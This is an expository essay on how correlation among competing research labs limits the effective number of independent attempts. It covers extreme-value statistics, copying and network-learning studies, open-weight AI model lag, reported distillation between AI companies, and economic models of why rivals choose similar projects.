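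A theorem for equally correlated normal draws shows that the limiting distribution of the maximum depends on ρ ln n, where ρ is the correlation and n is the number of draws. If this product tends to zero as n grows, the limit is the same Gumbel distribution as for independent draws. If it tends to infinity, the common component dominates and the limit is normal. If it converges to a positive, finite value τ, the limit is the sum of a Gumbel variable shifted down by τ and a normal variable with variance 2τ. The shift comes from the smaller private component, and the extra variance comes from the common one.

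A correlation is weak only if it is small compared with 1/ln n, where n is the number of labs. This threshold falls as the field grows, from 0.14 for a thousand labs to 0.07 for a million. A correlation of 0.1 is close to the threshold in both cases.

### Formulas that answer different questions

Several published formulas turn correlations into an effective number. For 1,000 draws with ρ = 0.5 they give very different results:

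| Formula | What it is meant to match | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Expected best (exact) | The average best result | 56 |
| n^(1−ρ) | The average best result, for very large n | 32 |
| Kish | The precision of an average | 2 |
| Nyholt | The number of tests to correct for | 750 |
| Li and Ji | The number of tests to correct for | 501 |
| Galwey | The number of tests to correct for | 531 |

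The formula for the precision of an average, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), comes from survey sampling and is usually named after the statistician Leslie Kish. It is suitable for judging how promising a new method is in general from the labs' results. For that purpose, a thousand labs provide only as much information as two independent ones, because every result contains the same √ρ Z.

The other three formulas come from genetics. A genome-wide study may test hundreds of thousands of genetic markers for a link with a disease, and markers near each other on a chromosome are often correlated. Researchers want to limit the familywise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive. A false positive is a result that passes the significance threshold by luck, so this rate is the chance that the best of many draws passes a high threshold.

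All three use the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the total variation lies along one of n uncorrelated directions. With equal correlations, one large eigenvalue of 1 + (n − 1)ρ represents what the draws have in common, and the other n − 1 eigenvalues equal 1 − ρ. Dale Nyholt's formula, which is equivalent to an earlier one by James Cheverud, is

1 + (n − 1)(1 − V/n),

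where V is the variance of the eigenvalues. V is zero for independent draws, which gives n, and equals n for identical draws, which gives 1. The formula is a straight line between these two cases. Equal correlations give V = nρ², so the effective number is 1 + (n − 1)(1 − ρ²), or about 750 in the example. Nothing in the derivation concerns the best draw.

Li and Ji count one for every eigenvalue of at least 1 and add the fractional parts of all the eigenvalues. Galwey squares the sum of the eigenvalues' square roots and divides by the sum of the eigenvalues.

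Halle, Djurovic and colleagues (2018), in *Is the familywise error rate in genomics controlled...*, checked whether using these numbers controls the familywise error rate, as geneticists intend. They set each method's threshold to give an error rate of 5% and computed the actual rate. With 1,000 equally correlated tests and ρ = 0.1, the rates were 4.9% for Nyholt's formula, 5.2% for Galwey's and 5.3% for Li and Ji's. At ρ = 0.4 they were 3.2%, 4.0% and 4.2%, so all three methods were too strict.

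When correlation instead weakened with distance along a chain, Galwey's method and Li and Ji's method were too lenient, with error rates of 7% and 8% respectively at a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours.

The researchers also used the first 1,000 markers on chromosome 22 from a study of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Direct numerical integration gave an effective number of 702. The Cheverud and Nyholt formula gave 994, with an error rate of 3.5%. Li and Ji's formula gave 424, with an error rate of 7.8%, and Galwey's gave 397, with an error rate of 8.3%. A method by Gao and colleagues, which counts the eigenvalues needed to explain 99.5% of the variation, came closest with 615 and an error rate of 5.7%.

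Among the approximate methods, only the researchers' own, which uses the joint behaviour of pairs of tests, kept the error rate at or below 5% in every example. It did so partly because it is conservative. With equal correlations of 0.4, its error rate was 2.8%, further below 5% than that of Nyholt's method.

Halle and colleagues point out that the eigenvalue formulas give the same effective number whatever error rate the researcher chooses, but the correct number depends on that rate. In the one-sided example with ρ = 0.5, the correct number is about 250 when the chance of any exceedance is 5%, so Nyholt's 750 is about three times the correct number even for its intended purpose.

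### Higher levels make more draws count

The definition log P / log F(x) gives the effective number for passing any particular level x. These are the results for 1,000 normal draws with ρ = 0.5:

| Share of single draws that exceed the level | Chance that the best of 1,000 independent draws exceeds it | Chance with ρ = 0.5 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | almost 100% | 91% | 23 |
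| 1 in 100 | almost 100% | 48% | 65 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 14% | 155 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 2.9% | 300 |
| 1 in a million | 0.10% | 0.063% | 630 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00010% | 0.000092% | 920 |

At an ordinary level, independent labs would almost never all fail, but labs that share a poor common component quite often do. At an extreme level, all the labs nearly always fail, and draws are wasted only when several labs succeed at once. If the draws are normally distributed, such overlap becomes rare as the level rises, and the effective number of draws approaches the full 1,000 for any ρ below 1.

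Dey (2021), in *Behaviour of FWER in Normal Distributions*, simulated 10,000 sets of 500 equally correlated draws at each of many values of ρ, and measured how often at least one draw in a set exceeded a threshold that a single draw exceeds with probability 1 in 10,000. With independent draws, this would happen in 4.9% of sets. The simulated share was 4.5% at ρ = 0.1, 2.0% at ρ = 0.5 and 0.3% at ρ = 0.9, which correspond to about 460, 200 and 28 independent draws. At ρ = 0.5, the number of independent draws with the same average maximum as the 500 correlated draws is 39, not 200.

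Even in a very small family of tests, adding a similar test can do little to raise the effective number of independent tests. Li and Yang (2009), in *Fractal Characterizations of MAX Statistical Distribution in Genetic Association Studies*, simulated three tests of the same genetic data, each suited to a different way a gene might cause disease. The tests for recessive and dominant genes together counted as almost two independent tests. Adding a third test for the case in between raised the total to only about 2.1, at a threshold that 5% of single tests exceed.

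As the threshold rises, the effective number approaches n only if the field stays the same size. Suppose instead that the field grows and the threshold rises with n so that the expected number of exceedances stays constant, as it does when geneticists divide a 5% significance level by the number of tests. *FWER Goes to Zero for Correlated Normal* (2021) proves that, for any fixed positive ρ, the chance of at least one exceedance then tends to zero. The exceedances become concentrated in a few very lucky fields. The effective number still grows, but its share of n tends to zero.

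The result also holds for unequal correlations if they all stay above some positive minimum. *Asymptotics in Multiple Hypotheses Testing under Dependence* (2024) extends it from the normal to other distributions with similarly thin tails. But convergence is slow. According to Dey, it takes about 100 million tests to bring the error rate close to zero, so for a field of a few hundred labs the table above is much more informative than the limit.

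### Tail dependence

How often great results coincide depends on tail dependence, the chance that one draw is extremely good given that another is. For two draws X₁ and X₂ with the same distribution, the coefficient of tail dependence is the limit of P(X₂ > x | X₁ > x) as x rises. A coefficient of 0 means the greatest results almost never coincide, and 1 means they almost always do.

For jointly normal draws, the tail-dependence coefficient is zero whenever ρ is below 1. With ρ = 0.5, if one lab passes a level that one draw in a hundred exceeds, another given lab has a 13% chance of passing it too. That chance falls to 5% at the one-in-a-thousand level and to less than half a percent at the one-in-a-million level. To reach an extreme level, a lab generally needs exceptional luck of its own as well as a good common component, and other labs don't share that luck.

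Heavy tails change this. Malevergne and Sornette (2002), in *Tail Dependence of Factor Models*, studied stock returns that combine a market-wide factor with company-specific noise. The coefficient of tail dependence between the stock and the market is zero if the factor has a normal, exponential or other tail that falls faster than any power, whatever the noise is like. If the factor and the noise have power-law tails with the same exponent, the coefficient is usually between 0 and 1.

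This is because, as in the autoregression with power-law noise, a lab's great result comes from either a huge common component or a huge private one, and hardly ever from two moderately large ones. If it comes from the common component, every other lab has a great result too; otherwise, the others probably have nothing special. The coefficient is thus the share of great results that come from the common component. *Hedging Extreme Co-Movements* works out the coefficient between two stocks that share a factor, including when the factor multiplies the noise instead of adding to it. The coefficient is again zero if the returns have thin tails.

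If each lab's result is the sum of a component common to all labs and a private one, both with the same power-law distribution, half of all great results come from the common component, so the tail-dependence coefficient is 1/2. A thousand labs have a thousand chances of a huge private component but only one chance of a huge common one. The chance that at least one lab passes a very high level is therefore proportional to 1,001, compared with 2,000 if each lab drew both components independently. The field is equivalent to about 500 independent draws, and raising the level further doesn't bring that number closer to 1,000.

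When the common and private components have different tail exponents, the one with the heavier tail determines the extreme results. If that is the common component, the labs share nearly all great results and a thousand labs count as one draw, whereas if it is the private component, they count as a thousand. The effective number of draws therefore depends more on whether breakthroughs come mostly from methods that everyone uses or from what a single lab does differently than on how similar the labs' ordinary results are.

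Ordinary correlation doesn't determine how likely two labs' results are to be extreme together. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* compares models with a normal factor and models with a Student factor, which is bell-shaped but has power-law tails. In the normal model, the coefficient of tail dependence is zero whether the correlation between the labs' results is 0.2 or 0.8. In a Student model with exponent 3, it is 11% at a correlation of 0.2 and 89% at 0.8.

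Correlation might be undefined for the most valuable research, because it requires a finite variance. A power law with an exponent of 2 or less doesn't have one, and all the exponents that Scherer and colleagues fitted to the rewards from innovation were below 2. Any sample would still have a correlation coefficient, but the coefficient would depend heavily on the few largest values.

Tail dependence is hard to measure directly because extreme results are rare. Malevergne and Sornette estimated the exponents and the strength of the common factor from a larger part of the data, then calculated the coefficient from them. They tested the method on daily returns of New York stocks from 1962 to 2000, leaving the market's ten largest losses out of the estimation. The coefficients agreed well with how often a stock's own large losses fell on those ten days, except in the crash of October 1987, when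 more stocks fell together than the model implied. These results are for share prices, and the exponents and the common factor may not be similar in research.

For more than two draws, statisticians use the stable tail dependence function. When every draw has the same threshold, the effective number of draws approaches this function's value as the threshold rises. The value ranges from 1, if great results always coincide, to n, if they never do. *Structured linear factor models for tail dependence* (2025) develops ways to estimate the function when draws depend on several common factors. This is closer to how labs work when they share some methods with everyone and others with only a few rivals.

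### Schools of labs

Labs are usually more alike within a school, meaning a group that shares training or a preferred approach, than between schools. Adding a second common component to the model captures this:

X = √b Z + √(w − b) S + √(1 − w) Y.

All labs share Z, labs in the same school share S, and each lab has its own Y. Two labs in the same school have correlation w, and two labs in different schools have a lower correlation, b.

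If w = 0.5 and b = 0, a thousand labs in a single school have the same expected best as 56 independent draws. Divided equally between two schools, they match about 120 draws, with five schools about 260, and with twenty about 550. Splitting the one school into two raises the expected best by 0.28 standard deviations, twice as much as doubling the number of labs to 2,000 within one school.

A modest correlation between schools removes part of this benefit. With twenty schools and b = 0.1, the thousand labs count as about 370 draws. The average correlation over all pairs is 0.12. A field where every pair had that correlation would count as about 500 draws, so the average alone overstates this field's diversity.

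When schools are fully independent, the chances that each stays below a given level multiply. Their effective numbers therefore add, as long as they all refer to the same level, a condition Halle and colleagues stress. They divided 1,000 tests into 100 independent blocks of ten, with a correlation of 0.7 inside each block. Applying Nyholt's formula to each block and adding the results gives 559, but applying it to the whole correlation matrix gives 996. The error rates they computed imply a true figure of about 790.

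Projects can also overlap without falling into separate schools. Suppose each project combines two of n techniques, and two projects have correlation r if they share a technique and zero otherwise. Heiny, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications*, study normal draws with this pattern, in which r cannot exceed 1/2. Earlier work had proved, for r up to 1/3, that the best draw behaves as if all the draws were independent. Heiny and colleagues extend this result to any fixed r below 1/2, and to r that approaches 1/2 as n grows, provided 1 − 2r stays much larger than log log n/√(log n).

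At r = 1/2 the private component disappears, and the best project is the one that combines the two best techniques. With 45 techniques there are 990 pairs, and the expected value of the best is about 2.84, the same as for roughly 270 independent draws. If all 990 projects instead shared one common component with correlation 0.5, they would be equivalent to only about 56 independent draws. In the sparse field, each project is correlated with fewer than a tenth of the others, and no single low draw lowers them all.

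### Dependence without correlation

A common component can add to everyone's result, but it could also determine how widely results vary or how high they can go. Biroli, Larralde and colleagues (2022) solve a general class of models that includes such cases in *Exact extreme, order and sum statistics in a class of strongly correlated system*. In these models, a shared condition is chosen at random, and the draws are independent given that condition. One can find the distribution of the best draw by applying the theory of independent draws to each possible condition and averaging over the conditions.

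If the private tail is thin or there is a ceiling, the best of many draws lies close to a value that the shared condition determines. With power-law tails, private luck remains as important as the shared condition, no matter how many draws there are.

Their examples concern particles that move independently along a line but jump back to the starting point together at random times. The shared condition is the time since the last jump. As a picture of research, this might be how long a whole field has had to explore since its last fresh start. The three kinds of movement produce very different effective numbers, calculated here by matching the average best of 1,000 draws:

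| Movement between jumps | Distribution given the shared time | 1,000 draws count as |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Normal, spreading out over time | 65 |
| Constant speed, up to a common limit | Bounded, with a ceiling that rises over time | 6 |
| Steps with power-law tails (exponent 1.5) | Power law | 860 |

In the diffusion example, every pair of particles has a correlation of exactly zero. If one particle has moved far to the right, another is still equally likely to have moved left or right. But the first particle's distance suggests that a long time has passed, so the other has probably moved far too, in one direction or the other. Researchers who measured only correlation would conclude that they had a thousand independent draws, but the expected best of those thousand is the same as that of 65 independent draws.

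Extra draws help least in the constant-speed example. For a given time, a thousand particles almost reach the ceiling and a million would get only slightly closer, so a million would still count as about six draws. Similarly, if a shared method or shared hardware limits what labs can achieve, extra labs with the same limit add almost nothing to the frontier. In the power-law example, by contrast, the effective number stays at about 86% of n as n grows, because each new lab still has its own chance of a result far beyond anything the others have found.

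## Copying between researchers and labs

A common component makes labs alike before they try anything. Labs also become more alike later by watching each other's results, which can help the frontier as well as hold it back. An attempt that only copies a known result doesn't raise the maximum. But a lab that has copied the best known result starts its next attempt from there instead of from its own best result, which is usually worse.

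### Wasted draws and better starting points

In a simple model that includes both effects, labs make n attempts in some period, and a share c of them are copies, which leaves (1 − c)n fresh draws. Each fresh draw adds a random gain to the lab's starting point, and the gains follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The best of n such gains averages about ln n + 0.58.

Labs that never copy start from their own best results. If these lie a distance d below the frontier B, the best new result averages B − d + ln n + 0.58. If labs copy, every fresh draw starts from B, but there are fewer of them, so the average is B + ln((1 − c)n) + 0.58. Copying therefore gives the better result when

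d > ln(1/(1 − c)).

The result does not depend on the size of the field. If half of all attempts are copies, copying is a net benefit as long as labs would otherwise trail the frontier by more than 0.69 times the average gain. If nine tenths are copies, that threshold rises to 2.3 times the average gain.

Losing draws does more harm when the distribution of gains has a heavy tail, so the frontier must be further ahead of the labs' own work for copying to be worthwhile. Suppose a fraction c of attempts are copies, and each gain multiplies quality by a factor that follows a Pareto distribution with exponent α. Copying is then worthwhile if the frontier is more than (1/(1 − c))^(1/α) times as good as the labs' own work. If half of all attempts are copies, this threshold is about 1.4 when α is 2 and rises to 2 when α is 1.

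Gaps of this size open up quickly. If 100 labs start level and each draws one exponential gain, the best of them is already 4.2 units ahead of the average. This is how far the frontier gets on average if each lab makes one attempt per round:

| | Fresh draws per round | Frontier after 1 round | Frontier after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying, each lab builds on its own work | 100 | 5.2 | 19.7 |
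| Half of attempts are copies | 50 | 4.5 | 45.0 |
| 90% are copies | 10 | 2.9 | 29.3 |
| 95% are copies | 5 | 2.3 | 22.8 |
| 98% are copies | 2 | 1.5 | 15.0 |

Over a single round, copying wastes attempts. Over ten rounds, a field in which 95 of the 100 labs only copy still gets further than one in which every lab works alone, and it falls behind only when three or fewer labs do fresh work. Labs working alone can't combine their gains, so if one has an excellent third round and another an excellent seventh, no lab benefits from both. If labs could start from the frontier without spending any attempts on copying it, they would reach 52.

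The model favors copying because it lets gains continue forever, however many labs build on the same result. Suppose instead that each lab begins with its own approach, and that every approach has a ceiling, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 20. If all the labs join the leader after the first round, they still make many draws of gains but have only one draw of a ceiling. They soon reach that ceiling, which averages about 24. If the labs stay apart, their best result takes more than ten rounds to get that far, but it eventually reaches the highest of the 100 ceilings, which averages about 104.

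Copying speeds progress as long as gains from different labs can be combined, but slows it when the leading approach stops producing gains and nobody has kept working on a better one.

People seem prone to converge in this way. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had participants guess numbers for a score and showed them their network neighbours' guesses and scores. In one experiment, members of a group tended to settle on similar solutions even though an equally good alternative existed.

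### Lazer and Friedman's simulation

The best-known simulation of copying is by David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007). In their model, 100 agents look for the best of about a million possible combinations of 20 yes-or-no choices. The payoff from each choice depends on five of the others, so many combinations are local peaks, meaning that no single change can improve them.

In each round, an agent looks at the agents it is connected to. If the best of them has a higher payoff, the agent copies its solution. If not, the agent changes one of its own 20 choices at random and keeps the change if its payoff rises.

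Lazer and Friedman compared networks that spread information quickly, such as one connecting every agent to every other, with slow ones, such as a line in which agents see only their immediate neighbours. The fully connected group was ahead early on because everyone soon adopted the best solution anyone had found, but it then got stuck on the peak that solution led to. On the line, good solutions spread slowly enough for agents elsewhere to climb other peaks first, and the group ended up with higher payoffs. The ceilings in the simple model produce the same pattern.

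### Mason and Watts's experiment

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, tested the idea on people and got the opposite result. They ran 256 web-based experiments with groups of 16. Players searched a map for hidden oil over 15 rounds, and each could see where three others had drilled and how much they had earned. Each group was connected in one of eight networks, which differed in how many steps information needed to cross the group.

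Groups that shared information did better on average than people searching independently. Fast networks did better than slow ones, even though the map had properties that were supposed to favour slow ones. People in the fast networks also explored more, so rapid communication had not made them settle on a solution early.

One explanation is that people and simulated agents differ in how they choose whom to copy. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated 100 agents searching for high-payoff combinations of 15 yes-or-no choices and gave them one of two rules for copying. Under the best-member rule, which Lazer and Friedman's agents had followed, an agent samples some of its contacts and considers the solution with the highest payoff. Under the conformity rule, it considers the most common solution in the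 sample. Under either rule, the agent adopts the solution only if it has a higher payoff than the agent's current one, and otherwise tries changing one of its own choices.

On a landscape with many peaks, slow networks did better under the best-member rule and fast networks did better under conformity. This is because a new best solution is rare at first, so conformists seldom adopt it right away, which leaves more time for exploration. A fast network then helps good solutions spread. With samples of three contacts, conformity also produced much better long-run results than copying the best member, which was quicker but soon left the whole population with a single solution.

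Barkoczi and Galesic found the same reversal on the kind of landscape that Mason and Watts had used. They could not observe the players' strategies, but Mason and Watts's data suggest that players were disproportionately likely to copy a location when two or three of their neighbours had chosen it. That makes the explanation plausible, though Mason and Watts's study also differs from Lazer and Friedman's in other ways. Mason and Watts's players had only fifteen rounds, and fast networks were also ahead early in Lazer and Friedman's simulation. Each player could see at most three others, whereas each agent in Lazer and Friedman's fully connected network could see 99.

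Slow networks have helped groups of people too, so the difference can't simply be that one study used computers and the other used people. In the data science contests in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, groups with slow networks did better in every trial, in both their best and their average solutions. People in these contests had strong incentives to improve their solutions at every step. Such incentives probably push people towards copying whoever is ahead, in which case Barkoczi and Galesic's account would predict this result.

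### The best result and the average result

Most of this research measures the average payoff in a group, but the frontier depends only on the best payoff. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, measured both in simulated groups of 16 agents searching a landscape of solutions for higher payoffs. Each agent can see the payoffs of the solutions next to its own, plus a few more distant ones that match its particular skill. An agent that copies adopts its best contact's solution if that has a higher payoff than any solution it can see itself. An agent that collaborates uses its contacts' skills to see more of the solutions around its own, then moves to the best one it can see.

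On a landscape with one peak, groups that shared information in any form did slightly better than groups of agents working alone. With many peaks, the best solution from a fully connected group that only copied was worse than the best from the same number of agents working alone, because copying reduced the range of solutions the group explored. Copying did raise the group's average, though. Collaboration produced the best solutions but left some members far behind. A little copying was enough to bring them up eventually.

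This is another form of the simple model's trade-off. A second agent on the same slope will often climb the same peak, so moving it there adds little to the maximum. But in the model without ceilings, every lab that reaches the frontier gets a new chance of a large gain. Whether copying raises or lowers the frontier therefore depends on whether labs that start from the same place then try different things.

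Akçakır and colleagues offer a second way to reconcile the earlier findings. The line did better than the fully connected network when their agents only copied, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, but the fully connected network did better on both measures when the agents only collaborated, as fast networks had in Mason and Watts's experiment. This explanation seems to fit that experiment less directly than Barkoczi and Galesic's does, since the players searching for oil had no special skills to lend each other. However, a player could still learn where to look next from the places where others had drilled, without copying any one of them.

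The timing of copying also matters in a well-connected group. Agents that collaborated first and copied later got much of the benefit of both, because they explored widely before they converged.

### Sharing evidence instead of solutions

Researchers can also lose variety without copying anyone's solution, if they all see the same discouraging evidence. The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued this in 2007 using a model in which scientists choose between two methods. They know how often the old method works, but they don't yet know that the new one is slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks more promising and shares the results with neighbours in a network.

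Only scientists who use the new method produce evidence about it. If an unlucky run of results reaches everyone, they may all go back to the old method, and then no one produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. In a sparse network, the unlucky results reach only some scientists, and others keep testing the new method. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups were more likely to settle on the better method but took longer.

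In a later paper, Zollman used research on stomach ulcers as an example. In 1954 a study of biopsies from more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it only in the 1980s, and they were right. Zollman thought the field might have been better off if fewer researchers had read the negative study. He also found that stubborn scientists can preserve variety, as a sparse network can. Combining the two is a bad idea because the group may then take far too long to agree.

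Later tests narrowed the argument. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) varied the number of scientists, the amount of data each one collects and the difference between the two methods. Sparse networks had a clear advantage only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, little data and two methods that were almost equally good. In easier cases, nearly every network found the better method, and the well-connected ones found it sooner. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja (2020) changed several of Zollman's simplifying assumptions, including how scientists interact and how they judge which theory to pursue. They concluded that the effect of communication depends heavily on the circumstances.

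Less communication therefore helps with correlated research only in some cases. It looks most useful where evidence is scarce and researchers could easily mistake an early failure for proof that the whole approach doesn't work.

### How quickly open-weight models catch up

None of these studies observed AI labs, which keep most of their experiments secret. The closest public measure of how fast results spread between labs is how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, lag behind competing closed models. Users can reach closed models only through the developer's service.

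In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on an index that combines several tests and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach its score. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

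Part of this lag is the time since the last release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag then grew by another 29 days. On the day of release, the lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo. These figures show no obvious trend.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags, especially for cybersecurity. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai was the top open-weight model on a cybersecurity index by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that it matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested two slightly older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind, compared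 with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. On general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

The measured lag of open models can depend more on the choice of test than on the choice of model. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public data, but eight to ten months on those with private data. One possible reason is that developers can match a result more easily when they can study the test. If so, followers have caught up less than the shortest published lags suggest.

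Release dates also don't reliably show when a lab made a discovery. As Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Rivals can't copy the outputs of a model that only the lab can use, although ideas can still spread through papers, conversations and staff who change jobs.

### How much of the catching up is distillation

Distillation is the most direct form of copying between AI labs. Developers collect answers from a strong model, the teacher, and train another model, the student, to produce similar ones. This can give the student some, but not all, of the teacher's skills at a fraction of the cost of developing them, though training the student still takes computing power.

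In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said this distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy and had made their development significantly faster and cheaper. For example, they alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

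The advisory is more useful as evidence that distillation happens than as a measure of its effect, because it doesn't estimate how good the student models would have been without distillation. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1 first came out. The data from GPT-5 can only have gone into later versions.

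AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report from November, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. An American model's answer to a hard question can be expensive, but a Chinese team can reuse it after paying for it once.

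Reuters' sources also disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official said Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this, describing distillation as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were unnamed, and none offered a way to separate the factors. Amazon is not among the companies the agencies accused, and its model, Ergo, is further behind than Moonshot's. But the two companies differ in far more than their use of distillation, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect either.

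In the simple model, distillation reduces d, the distance between a follower and the frontier. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original innovation and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. In that case, a follower's model would be little more than a repeat of its teacher's draw. But if the follower combines what it has copied with new ideas of its own, it adds chances of a better result that the leader would not have had.

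### What a short lag reveals

A lag of three to seven months is good evidence that a released capability doesn't remain exclusive for long. The lag doesn't show whether the followers copied the result, reconstructed it from published hints or found it independently. It also doesn't show whether copying has advanced the frontier. Every open-weight release for which Raschka gives a figure was behind the best closed model on that index when it came out.

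The lag between the leader and its followers can be short even if copying has held back the frontier. The lag measures how close the followers are to the leader, and in Akçakır and colleagues' simulations, copying narrowed that gap while making the best solution worse. If every member of a group converged on the same mediocre peak, the lag would be zero.

The lag is even weaker evidence of how similar the labs' unpublished attempts are. Two followers could both match a leading model after three months, with the same scores, whether they had run the same experiments or entirely different ones. Labs that face the same incentives can also choose the same projects without copying each other. A long lag doesn't prove that a lab tried different ideas, because a lab with less computing power may try all the same ideas more slowly.

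The number of new, distinct draws depends mostly on work that never appears in a released model, including failed experiments and approaches a lab dropped after a week. Labs rarely publish records of this work, and an index of finished models can't replace those records.

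## Why competing researchers choose similar projects

Labs can end up running the same experiments without seeing each other's work, because each picks the project that looks best for itself. In several economic models, competition makes research projects more alike than they should be, but the result depends on what unusual projects cost, how the market rewards winners and whether one firm can shut another out.

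### Two teams and one prize

In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) observed that scientists working independently often make the same discovery, and asked whether competition produces too many of these coincidences.

In their model, two teams work on the same problem. Each chooses a project on a line from 0 to 1, with one team on each side of the midpoint. The closer the two projects are, the more correlated their results are. Projects in the middle are conventional and cheap, and costs rise faster and faster towards either end. The teams choose at the same time, and each knows the other's costs and possible rewards.

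Only the better of the two results has any value to society. The team that achieves it receives its full value, and the other team gets nothing. Real inventors usually capture much less, but Dasgupta and Maskin wanted to rule out underpayment as the cause of whatever went wrong.

One team always receives the whole value of the better result, so the expected value to society is the sum of the two teams' expected rewards. If a team moves away from its rival, the correlation between their results falls, and one team is more likely to do well when the other does badly. This raises the mover's chance of winning when the rival fails, but it also raises the rival's chance of winning when the mover fails. The mover ignores the second benefit because the rival receives it, and the mover bears the whole extra cost of the more unusual project. Both teams therefore stay too close to the middle, and the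 market's projects are too highly correlated (Dasgupta and Maskin's Proposition 2).

The effect is easier to see when projects can only succeed or fail. If each team succeeds with probability p and their results have correlation c, both succeed with probability p² + c·p(1 − p). At least one succeeds with probability 2p − p² − c·p(1 − p). These are the values for p = 0.3:

| Correlation | Both succeed | Exactly one succeeds | At least one succeeds | Effective number of draws |
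|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 42% | 51% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 21% | 40.5% | 1.46 |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 30% | 1 |

Dasgupta and Maskin's Proposition 3 separately covers the case where all projects cost the same but unusual ones are less likely to succeed. The market's projects are still too similar, even if the winner doesn't receive the full social value and the teams dislike risk.

Suppose two teams compete for a prize of 100 and are equally likely to win it if both succeed. Each has a 30% chance of success, with a correlation of 0.5, so each expects to win 20.25. If one team switched to an unrelated approach with a 20% chance of success, the chance that somebody solves the problem would rise from 40.5% to 44%. But that team's expected reward would fall to 17, while its rival's would rise to 27, so it doesn't switch. It would switch only if the unrelated approach had at least a 24% chance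 of success, although society would gain from the switch at any chance above 15%.

Excessive correlation doesn't always reduce the chance of success by much. Suppose the correlation is 1 minus the distance between the projects, as in Proposition 3, and the chance of success falls with the square of the distance from the midpoint, from 30% in the middle to 10% at the ends. The teams then choose projects with a correlation of 0.83, although 0.59 would be best. They make the equivalent of 1.15 independent draws instead of 1.37, but each project is a little more likely to succeed. The chance of at least one success is about 33%, compared with 35% at the optimum.

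### Why rivals don't simply spread out

The problem arises only if unusual projects have some disadvantage. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that if distance between projects reduced their correlation and changed nothing else, the two teams would move to opposite ends of the line, which would also be best for society. They cite *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986), which showed that neither firms nor society have any preference for correlation in itself. Competition even gives firms a reason to differ, because a success is worth less when a rival matches it.

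Unusual projects may be unattractive because of the price of materials, as Dasgupta and Maskin suggest, or because of their effect on careers. According to Bocconi University's introduction to the 2025 article *A Quest for Knowledge* by Christoph Carnehl and Johannes Schneider, researchers stay close to what they already know because they are more likely to succeed there, and grants, publications and tenure depend on success. Researchers may also choose similar projects because they share knowledge. In *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (1984), the working-paper version of Bhattacharya and Mookherjee's article, firms choose how heavily to rely on different "knowledge bases", which may be public or private. These choices affect how risky their projects are and how closely the results are correlated.

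Proposition 2 also assumes that good and bad results are symmetric around the middle of the range, which rules out the very skewed distributions that Scherer and colleagues found for the rewards from innovation. But the basic argument doesn't seem to need this assumption. If distance affects only correlation and cost, the two teams' results remain interchangeable after one of them moves. Each team then receives half of any increase in the expected best result, whatever the shape of the tail, and the team that moved still bears the whole cost.

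The number of competitors matters more. Suppose ten teams pursue the same approach, which has a 30% chance of working for all of them and otherwise works for none. Each team has a 3% chance of winning the prize. A team that switches to an unrelated approach improves its chances if the new approach is more than about 4% likely to work. That threshold would be 18% with two teams and 0.4% with a hundred. A large field of racing labs is therefore unlikely to leave a promising alternative untried.

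It may still put far too many teams on the favourite. If the only alternative has a 10% chance of working, about 79 of a hundred teams would settle on the favourite and 21 on the alternative. One team on each would give society the same chance of success.

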